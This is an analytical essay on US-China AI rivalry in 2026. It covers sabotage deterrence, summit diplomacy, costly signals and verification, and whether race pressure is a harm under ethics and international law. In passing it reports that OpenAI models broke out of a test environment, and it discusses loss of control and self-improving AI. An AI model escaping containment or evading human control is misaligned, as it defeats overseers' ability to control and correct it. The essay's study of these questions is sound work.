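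The most serious objection concerns escalation between nuclear powers. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the comparison of MAIM with mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires it to strike first at a rival that has not attacked anyone. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that appears harmless. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders would hardly risk a war to prevent it, and a rival that counts on these doubts will not feel deterred.

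A state that was at first unwilling to risk war by sabotaging a rival's AI project might also become willing later. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be most tempted to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. The threat of sabotage might therefore be too weak to discourage a superintelligence project in its early years, and become believable only when both governments had very little time left to talk.

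## Can a rival's advance lead to caution and talks instead?

The United States and China started talking about the dangers of AI without a sabotage crisis to prompt them. In 2026, while American AI advanced quickly, President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times and discussed those dangers each time. This would be hard to explain if one state's push always made its rival race. A rival's advance can also make a government more careful, either because it shows how dangerous the technology is or because the government begins to doubt that it can win.

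### When an advance reveals a danger

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Reaching that agreement took nine years and the Cuban missile crisis, and in the meantime the Soviet Union built its own hydrogen bombs. The treaty also permitted underground tests, so it reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race.

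Chinese reactions to American AI in 2026 were similarly mixed. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, treated the incident as a warning to everyone. It cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans will lose control of AI, and urged leading companies worldwide to fit their models with guardrails. But it also blamed the incident on America's neglect of safety and rejected giving up AI development.

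Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that month that governments needed early warning and emergency response systems and must ensure that AI "always remains under human control." ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says this put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda. State media also reported American fears, including in a Global Times article, translated by Cowhig in September, about three Anthropic researchers who warned that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

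The same advances also pushed Chinese engineers to compete. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, and *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap. Mythos therefore alarmed China's security minister but also gave Chinese companies a target, because showing what can go wrong usually also shows what is possible.

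### Why a state that fears losing may want limits

In 1967 Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to limits on missile defenses. Kosygin refused. A year later the US Senate voted to go ahead with the American system, and three days after that the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready for talks. Moscow had probably decided before the vote, but it had known for months that the system was coming. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972. Britain had made a similar calculation fifty years earlier. Deep in debt and unable to match an American building program, it gave up its naval supremacy and accepted equality in battleships.

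James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off, and his reasoning also applies to a race. Suppose two states are racing for a prize worth 1 and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. If the danger created by racing subtracts 0.1 from each state's expected gain, racing is worth 0.7 to the leader and 0.1 to the laggard. Both would gain from an agreement that gave the leader between 70 and 90 percent of the benefits. The table shows what happens if the laggard becomes more confident, and then if both sides see more danger.

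| Laggard's estimate of its own chances | Danger to each side | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest share the laggard lets it have | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| 50% | 0.1 | 70% | 60% | No |
| 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 70% | Yes |

A state that is behind in the race will settle for second place if it expects to lose. If it thinks it is catching up, it will settle only if it also comes to see the race as more dangerous. An American breakthrough can therefore make an agreement more likely by lowering China's hopes of winning and by raising both sides' fear of an accident. This argument leaves out the harder problem of whether either side would keep the agreement.

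It also leaves out pride, since a government that asks for limits may look as if it is losing. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Americans could say the same of Xi's appeals for human control. If each side treats the other's interest in talks as weakness, both have a reason to wait for better terms.

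### From Bletchley to Lima

Official talks began before either country had a model like Mythos. In November 2023 Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration was not binding, and China did not join a second agreement at the summit, on government testing of new models.

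Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round. But each country co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI that year.

The most specific result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their records of the meeting. They conceded little, since neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and outsiders cannot verify that either is keeping the promise. But two months earlier China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI at a conference in Seoul, so in Lima it at least accepted a limit on the most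 dangerous use.

China has meanwhile made its own proposals. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI and equal rights to develop it, and opposed exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later, Asia Times reports, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), a People's Daily article, presents these efforts as a service to the world. They are also a way to win customers and United Nations votes. None of the proposals would limit how fast China's companies build AI, though they give China more reason to look responsible.

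### Three meetings and two sets of records

The Trump administration was hostile to international AI rules from the start, yet it held talks with China in 2026. The two governments described each meeting differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails | The leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for incidents and a new name for AI | A channel for incidents, with more stress on trade and "strategic stability" |
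| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control |

The May meeting produced little more than an intention to talk. Trump told reporters on Air Force One that guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips had come up, which The Next Web (2026) considered more a procedural signal than a policy. A Chinese account, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, describes an agreement to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on shared guardrails for advanced models, but neither government published any. The leaders also announced a Board of Trade, but Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability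 in Beijing* points out that it excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls.

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on communications in a military crisis. The White House added that the dialogue would continue by November, and that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), a report on the leaders' closing talk by China's state news agency Xinhua, led with the wider relationship.

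Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," which was actually a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. A channel also works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

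The American and Chinese accounts differ most on the November meeting. On November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese record, reports Xi saying that the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It also has Xi speaking of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence, so the agreement on a name had not changed how Xi's government reported his remarks.

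Bessent described the leaders' agreement inconsistently. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied the requirement for human involvement to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later only to launching a "major military operation". A gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself would break the first version but not the second. Without a shared text, each government can choose the version that suits it.

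Trump also still opposed global rules. At the talks in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had welcomed dialogue but said that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Talks are compatible with this opposition, since two rivals can agree on a few limits without giving an international body power over either. But the opposition makes it less likely that outsiders will check whether the rivals keep to those limits.

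### How official was the *Qiushi* article?

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects the reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others thought it might be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also took "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

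*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee and prints Xi's speeches, but it also prints experwho emphasize different things, so publication there does not by itself settle the question. In May it had published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research academy, who repeated Xi's view that faster AI development was a strategic question for China. The November article did not call for slowing down, so it did not contradict him. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had been bolder in February. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts from an interview with him under the words "Better slow than sorry", though the newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

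Xi's repeated phrase about human control is better evidence of official policy than any of these articles. The *Qiushi* warning matters mainly because party officials read the journal to learn which ideas are acceptable. A warning addressed to them is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than one addressed to foreigners, and an official who wants stricter safety tests can now cite it. Nothing yet indicates that the government has told a company to slow down because of it.

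### Who should slow down first?

Many Chinese experts doubt that Americans who call for a slowdown mean it. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, quotes several of them on the September debate between American AI companies and Trump's officials. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thought the companies wanted to pressure China and keep it from narrowing the gap. He predicted that none would slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

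A Chinese state newspaper was unlikely to quote experts who praised an American plan. But Amodei did pair his proposal with tighter chip controls, and no leading American company had slowed down by itself. The article also cites Stanford University's finding that the best American models were only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones. A freeze offers China little by that measure, but it might appeal to a Chinese official who looked at computing power, where the gap is far wider.

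The fears may be real despite the experts' suspicion. People at Anthropic can be frightened of their own models and also want to stay ahead of China, and a slowdown that serves an American interest might still lower the risk for Chinese people. But the suspicion means that a warning from an American company, however sincere, will not reassure Beijing unless the company or its government also gives something up.

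Americans have the same doubts about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that the people who tell him this often admit they know little about China. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) argued that the September summit should be judged by whether China made measurable progress on its earlier commitments. That is a reasonable test, and Chinese officials could apply it to Washington's changing chip rules.

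### What makes a promise believable

A government's promises are weak evidence of its intentions when a government that means to cheat would make the same ones. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how states can get around this with costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state would accept but that a state planning to exploit its rival would find too damaging. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do.

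The effect can be large. Suppose that Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing would honor a mutual limit on AI. If a sincere government and an insincere one are equally likely to promise restraint, a promise leaves the figure at 40 percent. Now suppose that Beijing admits inspectors to its largest data centers, and that a sincere government would do this 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent. The new estimate is

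(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%

The tipping point in the earlier stag hunt was one half, so this signal would be enough, but the promise would not. Gorbachev could risk his cuts, though, because Soviet nuclear weapons still protected the country. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else might think any convincing signal is too dangerous to send.

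Verification makes caution and talks easier, because a state that can check what its rival is doing doesn't have to guess at the rival's character. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way. They would have much more trouble verifying a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because a program that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. Even an officer who must press a button to approve each decision may be accepting whatever the program recommends if there are only three seconds to respond.

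The other side also has to recognize restraint as restraint. Chinese officials could see Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos as an attempt to keep a weapon rather than as a precaution. ChinaTalk notes a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. Outsiders would likewise have trouble telling whether such limits came from caution or from a wish to keep an advantage.

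By these standards the steps of 2026 are weak. The dialogue took only officials' time. The "joint guardrails" have no published content, and the military understanding has no agreed wording and no means of inspection. None of these steps required either country to delay a model or give up any chips.

The incident channel has the most potential because using it could harm the government that does so. A government that tells its rival about an accident in one of its laboratories reveals a weakness and perhaps a secret. If it did so promptly, before the news leaked, the rival would learn something about its intentions that it could not learn from any summit statement. Before the September meeting, the United States proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. These might cover the worst accidents, but each government would decide which of its own accidents qualify.

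Meanwhile the competition continued. Before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington tightened its chip limits three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Afterward, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China built its own chip industry.

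Chinese researchers also kept working toward the self-improving systems that raised concern in *Qiushi*. In September, a group from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage path to AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). In November, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

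The talks can be serious even while these activities continue. The United States and the Soviet Union were building missiles throughout the negotiations that led to the 1972 treaty, and working groups that meet regularly can prepare an agreement that leaders are not yet ready to sign. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University observes that China and the United States value communication about AI even though their rivalry over chips and frontier models has not eased. American advances seem to have helped persuade both governments to talk, although Biden and Xi had already started such talks without them. There is no sign that the advances have slowed either country's program. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could start by agreeing on a version of the military understanding that both governments are willing to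 publish.

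## Is race pressure a harm, in ethics and in international law?

A government that complains about a rival's AI program usually claims both that the program leaves its own country worse off and that the rival has wronged it. The first claim can be true without the second. A shopkeeper loses money when a better shop opens across the street, but few people would say the new owner has wronged anybody.

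### Worse off than what?

Most philosophers who write about harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, according to which an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. More exactly, as Hanna (2015) puts it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event. That world differs from ours only as much as it must for the event not to happen.

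Here is an invented example. The numbers stand for how well country B is doing overall, counting its safety, wealth and independence.

| Situation | B's position |
|---|---|
| A has no frontier AI program | 10 |
| A has a program and B ignores it | 4 |
| A has a program and B races | 6 |

Once A has its program, racing is B's best choice, because it gives B 6 points instead of 4. Nobody forces B's officials to race, but B is still 4 points worse off than it would have been without A's program. A country can therefore make a free and sensible choice and still be harmed, just as a family that sensibly buys stronger locks after a string of burglaries has still lost the money it spent on them.

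Suppose instead that A's program was no threat. B would have stayed at 10 by ignoring it, but B's officials panicked, raced and ended up at 7. On the counterfactual account, A's program still left B 3 points worse off, since B would not have raced without it. But B could have avoided the whole loss, much as the United States could have avoided some of its missile spending if it had known how few missiles the Soviet Union had. In the first example, B loses at least 4 points whatever it does. The unavoidable loss is a better measure of what A's program does to B than the total loss, which also includes the effects of B's own mistakes.

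The answer depends heavily on the figure of 10, which describes a world nobody can observe. People who work on frontier AI often say that if they didn't build it, somebody else would. If a third country would have built the same system and left B at 6 anyway, B is no worse off because of A, and the counterfactual account implies that A did not harm B. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, and many consider it a serious fault in the account. A thief who takes your wallet a minute before another thief would have has surely harmed you. A similar problem arises if two countries build at once and either program alone would have put B at 6. Neither program then makes a difference by itself, though B has lost 4 points. Some philosophers reply that the two programs harm B together even if neither harms B individually.

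In AI, another country's program would seldom have had exactly the same effect as A's. If a third country would have needed two more years to build the same system, A's program deprived B of whatever it would have enjoyed in those two years. A's program may do much less harm if another country would have built the system anyway, but it still does some.

The account also has trouble with withheld benefits. If A's laboratories discover a safety technique and keep it to themselves, B is worse off than if they had published it, but it sounds odd to say that the laboratories harmed B. Export controls raise the same difficulty, because Chinese companies are worse off than they would be if American companies could sell them the best chips. Whether that is a harm or only the loss of a favor depends on whether China had a claim to keep buying them.

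### Rival accounts of harm

*What it means for an event to harm* defends a different view, which it calls a causal account with a historical baseline. It rejects simple counterfactual theories of causation, so an event can cause a loss even if something else would otherwise have caused it, which resolves the thief example. A historical baseline compares how people stand now with how they stood before the event, not with how they would have stood otherwise. If B was at 5 before A started its program and is at 6 now, it has gained, even though it could have reached 10. This is realistic because AI could make almost every country richer, including those that lose the race.

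Other philosophers, such as Seana Shiffrin, think harm need not involve a comparison. In their view, harming people means putting them in a bad condition, such as pain, injury or death, whatever their lives would otherwise have been like. A war or a lethal accident would therefore count as a harm, while a lower rank among nations hardly would.

The counterfactual account also has defenders. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses five objections, including that the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting them. If A's models also gave B new medicines worth 5 points, B would be at 11 when it raced, and A's program would not have harmed it overall. B's people might still live with a new danger. It seems reasonable to say that the program harmed them in one respect and helped them in another, and that the help does not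 settle whether A was entitled to create the danger.

Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* revises the account to consider only alternatives relevant to the question at hand. This is useful for AI because hardly anyone expects a great power to have no AI program. The question is usually whether it should move fast or carefully. If a careful program in A would have left B at 8, the harm from A's haste is 2 points, not 4.

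Ben Bradley saw real advantages in the counterfactual account but ultimately rejected it, and suggested that moral theory would do better without the concept of harm. His suggestion has some merit in the case of race pressure. People who agree on what A could have done instead, and on how B would have fared in each case, can still disagree about what A owed B, and a definition of harm won't resolve that.

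Much of the damage from race pressure is a higher chance of a disaster that may never happen. If B's score of 6 includes a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the catastrophe does not occur, B may end up no worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk is itself a harm. But a driver who speeds past a school has done something wrong even if no child is in the road, so people can object to a risk without settling that argument.

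### Losing a fair contest

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he did not think every harm justified interference. Someone who wins a job in a crowded field, or does best in an examination, gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill held that the losers have no legal or moral right to be protected from this, and that society should interfere only if the winner used methods that harm the general interest if allowed, such as fraud, treachery or force.

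If AI rivalry is a contest of this kind, B has a complaint if A steals its models, but not if A builds better ones. But Mill's rule rests on his view that humanity does better overall when people can pursue their aims without worrying about the competitors they will disappoint. A contest that endangers bystanders as well as competitors therefore needs a different justification.

Economists have a more precise version of Mill's distinction. Suppose A's companies cut the price of an AI service from $10 to $7 a month, and B's companies, with 100 million subscribers, have to match it. B's companies lose $300 million a month, but their customers gain the same amount, and people who would not pay $10 now sign up too. The loss is a transfer, and the world comes out slightly ahead. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and generally see no reason to prevent it when markets work well. The blog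 post *Wilkinson on Side Effects* says there has long been a clear theoretical basis for letting businesses harm each other through competition.

Factory smoke is different because when it makes the neighbors ill, nobody gains the health they lose. The owner doesn't pay for the illness, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner did. Real external costs like this are the usual reason for regulation or a tax.

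A price cut can still leave one country poorer. If all 100 million subscribers live in A, B's companies lose $300 million a month and nobody in B saves anything. Governments often respond to such losses with subsidies or tariffs, but a country that lost its car industry to a better foreign one would not normally claim that the foreigners had wronged it.

### Contests for position

Military rivalry differs from both ordinary market competition and factory pollution. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, has studied goods whose value depends on how they compare with what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But offered four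 weeks of vacation while others get six, or two weeks while others get one, most take the four weeks. People care more about their rank in housing than in vacation time, so they overspend on houses, and because everyone does this, nobody's rank improves.

Frank compares this to an arms race. A country may feel some discomfort if it lives less well than its rival, but it may lose its independence if its forces are weaker. Each country therefore moves money from consumption to arms, and both end up poorer and no safer. There would be no arms race if relative living standards mattered just as much, because falling behind in consumption would cancel out the gain from having more arms.

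In the lecture *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) argues that many losses of this kind pass Mill's test because they go beyond envy. A job candidate who buys an expensive suit lowers the other candidates' chances of making a good impression. People who buy very heavy cars endanger others, since the odds of dying in a collision rise about fivefold when one of these vehicles hits an ordinary car. Frank is more cautious about hurt feelings, because a government that compensated people for them might encourage complaints. By that standard, a country that merely dislikes coming second has a weaker case than one whose security is at stake.

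Frank also says that harm to others is necessary but not sufficient for the state to intervene, because prevention can do more harm than it avoids. He takes this point from the economist Ronald Coase, who gave the example of a noisy factory next to a doctor's office. The noise harms the doctor, but banning it would harm the factory owner. If the two can't bargain, Coase thought, the burden should fall on whichever of them can adjust more cheaply. For AI, the question is whether A could slow down at less cost than B could protect itself. B may be able to repair the flaws in its software fairly cheaply, but it cannot protect itself from a system that nobody can control, however much it spends.

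Mises Daily, published by the free-market Mises Institute, objects that Frank exaggerates how often such contests escalate. People who only want to equal their neighbors stop once they have caught up, and even those who want to surpass them may stop when the cost gets too high. Richardson's equations also allow an arms race to level off. But even then, both countries may still be paying for weapons that cancel each other out.

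### Lost markets and added danger

AI rivalry has something in common with price competition, contests for position and factory smoke, because it can cost B three different things.

| What B loses | Who gains from B's loss | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI products | A's companies and customers everywhere | A price cut |
| Power relative to A | A, until B catches up | An arms race |
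| Safety from catastrophe | Nobody | Factory smoke |

B's weakest complaint is about lost sales. Its complaint about lost power is stronger, but A can usually make the same complaint about B, and each side's efforts bring some ordinary benefits. A model that a government funded to keep up with a rival may also help find a drug, while an unfired missile is almost entirely wasted.

The added risk of catastrophe is different because no winner's gain offsets it. It also falls on people who never entered the contest, and those who lose can't try again or be compensated. Mill's argument for tolerating the disappointment of losers depends on competition benefiting everyone, and a global disaster would wipe out those benefits. This objection applies only to the extent that the race raises the danger. In some of the formal models, a rival's progress makes a country more careful, and then there is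 no added risk. Race pressure also accounts only for the danger that comes through B's response. Whether B's choice shifts the blame for that danger to B is a separate question.

### Governments, their people and everyone else

B's government and its people may fare differently, which a single score for B hides. Suppose racing takes B's officials from 4 to 6, because they gain larger budgets, more secrecy and more prestige, but takes ordinary citizens from 5 to 3, because they pay the taxes and live with the risk. The government would race at its citizens' expense, so it would be misleading for it to speak as the victim. The citizens have the better complaint, against both governments, even in a democracy if officials exaggerated the foreign threat.

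People in third countries have the strongest complaint. If A's program alone carries a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and B's response adds another 3 percentage points, then a country of 50 million people with no frontier AI program faces an expected loss of 2.5 million lives, 1.5 million of them due to B's response. Its people did not choose the race and had no chance of winning it. They may benefit from the competition through cheaper AI and better medicines, but nobody asked them whether they would accept the danger in exchange.

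A's own citizens face the same catastrophe, but their government is supposed to answer to them, which at least gives them a way to object that foreigners lack.

### The no-harm rule

In the early twentieth century, sulfur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that cause injury by fumes in another country, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) treats this award as the first recognition of a duty to prevent environmental harm across borders.

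The International Court of Justice has also stated a wider duty. In 1949, after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, it held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in state A and shut down hospitals in state B would be much like fumes that drift across a border, since something harmful would have crossed from A to B. Race pressure is harder to treat as cross-border harm, because nothing harmful has left A when B's government shortens its safety tests in response to A's lead. B would also have to name the right that A had violated, and no state has a general right to stay level with its rivals.

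### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft rules for the United Nations, set out the most detailed version of the duty in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover lawful activities that involve "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences." Under them, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm, or at least to reduce the risk as far as possible.

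Parts of this suit frontier AI well. The risks that count include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers describe the danger of losing control of AI. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer would have known, so a government can't use its failure to look for risks as an excuse. It also has to keep checking, because new knowledge may show that an activity once thought safe is not.

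A government also could not simply blame its companies or its own weak laws. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough. An older case arose because Britain let the warship *Alabama* leave a British port to fight for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral country's duty to change its laws if they were not good enough.

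But the phrase "physical consequences" excludes race pressure. The commission chose it to leave out harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, because it wanted a manageable subject. Its commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles don't cover the risk that the owner might use the weapons in a war, because storing them does not entail using them. They do cover the risk that the stockpile could blow up by accident, because that danger lies in the explosives themselves.

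A loss of control in A's AI laboratory is like the explosion. Even that comparison is open to dispute, because the activity itself must have a physical quality, and it is unclear whether software has one. B's decision to race is even less like the explosion than the use of weapons in war is, because A does not make that decision.

The articles also have limited legal force. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page on the project's history, lists no treaty based on them, and an introductory note from the United Nations records only that the General Assembly took note of them. States still have a duty of prevention under customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. But where the articles go further than custom, a government can ignore them. Even under the articles, a threatened state could ask for information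 and consultation but could not veto the activity.

### Arms, alliances and trade

In the 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined its harbors. It argued, among other things, that Nicaragua was building up its army beyond any reasonable need and that this proved Nicaragua meant to attack. The International Court of Justice (1986) declined to consider whether the build-up was excessive. It held that international law does not limit the level of any state's armaments except through rules that the state itself has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

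The largest legal obstacle to treating race pressure as a wrong is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, which found that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. If a state that has accepted no limit may build as many tanks as it likes, however much this alarms its neighbors, it is hard to see why it may not train a more powerful model. The judgment also says that alliances are a matter of each state's own foreign policy, whatever their effect on the military balance, so a country has no legal claim to a stable balance of power.

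The passage, however, is about how much a state arms, not how carefully it handles its weapons. A government allowed to own explosives must still store them safely. States can also accept limits, as they did with biological weapons. And the court was rejecting an excuse for using force. By the same reasoning, the freedom to build that protects A from complaint also protects B from attack, and a government that sabotaged a rival's data centers could not justify itself merely by saying that the rival's AI program had grown too large.

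The judgment also bears on export controls. The court said that a state need not continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it. It found that the American embargo of 1985 defeated the purpose of a friendship and commerce treaty with Nicaragua, but that an earlier 90 percent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota did not. So China has no general right to American chips. Any legal complaint would have to rest on a specific agreement, and trade agreements usually make exceptions for national security.

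### Many contributors to one danger

The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion comes closest to a law for shared global dangers. The court held that the duty to prevent harm covers global environmental problems, rejecting some governments' argument that it applies only when damage passes directly from one state to another, as in the Trail Smelter case. It also held that states can breach the duty through small contributions that do serious damage only in combination.

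The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must do what it reasonably can but does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm and on the state's capabilities. The court called the standard for climate change stringent, because the science is settled and the danger affects every country. States must also regulate private companies, and a government that fails to do so is responsible for its own failure, not for what the companies did.

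Several other points in the opinion would help a country that wanted to complain about a dangerous AI program:

- A state can break its duty before any damage occurs. A claimant has to prove damage only if it wants reparation.
- An injured state can hold one contributor responsible without bringing a claim against all of them.
- The fact that damage had several causes does not by itself free a state from paying, although the claimant must still show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury.
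- States owe the duty to protect the climate to the whole international community, so a country can object even if it has suffered no special injury.

The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind anyone directly, and it is about the environment. Greenhouse gas emissions also differ from AI race pressure in two ways. Scientists can estimate each country's past emissions in tons, but nobody has a similar unit for a country's contribution to AI risk. And greenhouse gases add up in the atmosphere however governments react to each other, while A's program increases the risk from B's only if B's officials react to it.

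The climate equivalent of race pressure would be a country subsidizing coal-fired steel and so pushing its competitors to do the same. The court says that fossil fuel subsidies may put a state in breach of its obligations. But the breach would be the state's failure to protect the climate from emissions, and the court does not hold that state responsible for the subsidies its competitors introduced in response.

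One passage could take the law further. States must assess the possible cumulative effects of the activities they plan, including effects that are small alone but serious in combination with other activities. If the same duty applied to AI, A would have to consider how dangerous its program would be if B had one too. A lawyer could then argue that B's reaction is one of the foreseeable interactions, especially if A's own officials had predicted it. That would extend the law considerably, and the same argument would apply to nearly everything great powers do, since rivals also react to trade deals, satellites and aircraft carriers.

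### The right to life and the problem of compensation

Another argument is based on the danger to human life rather than to the environment. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They draw on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. It holds that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive measures when the harm could be irreversible. They combine this with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

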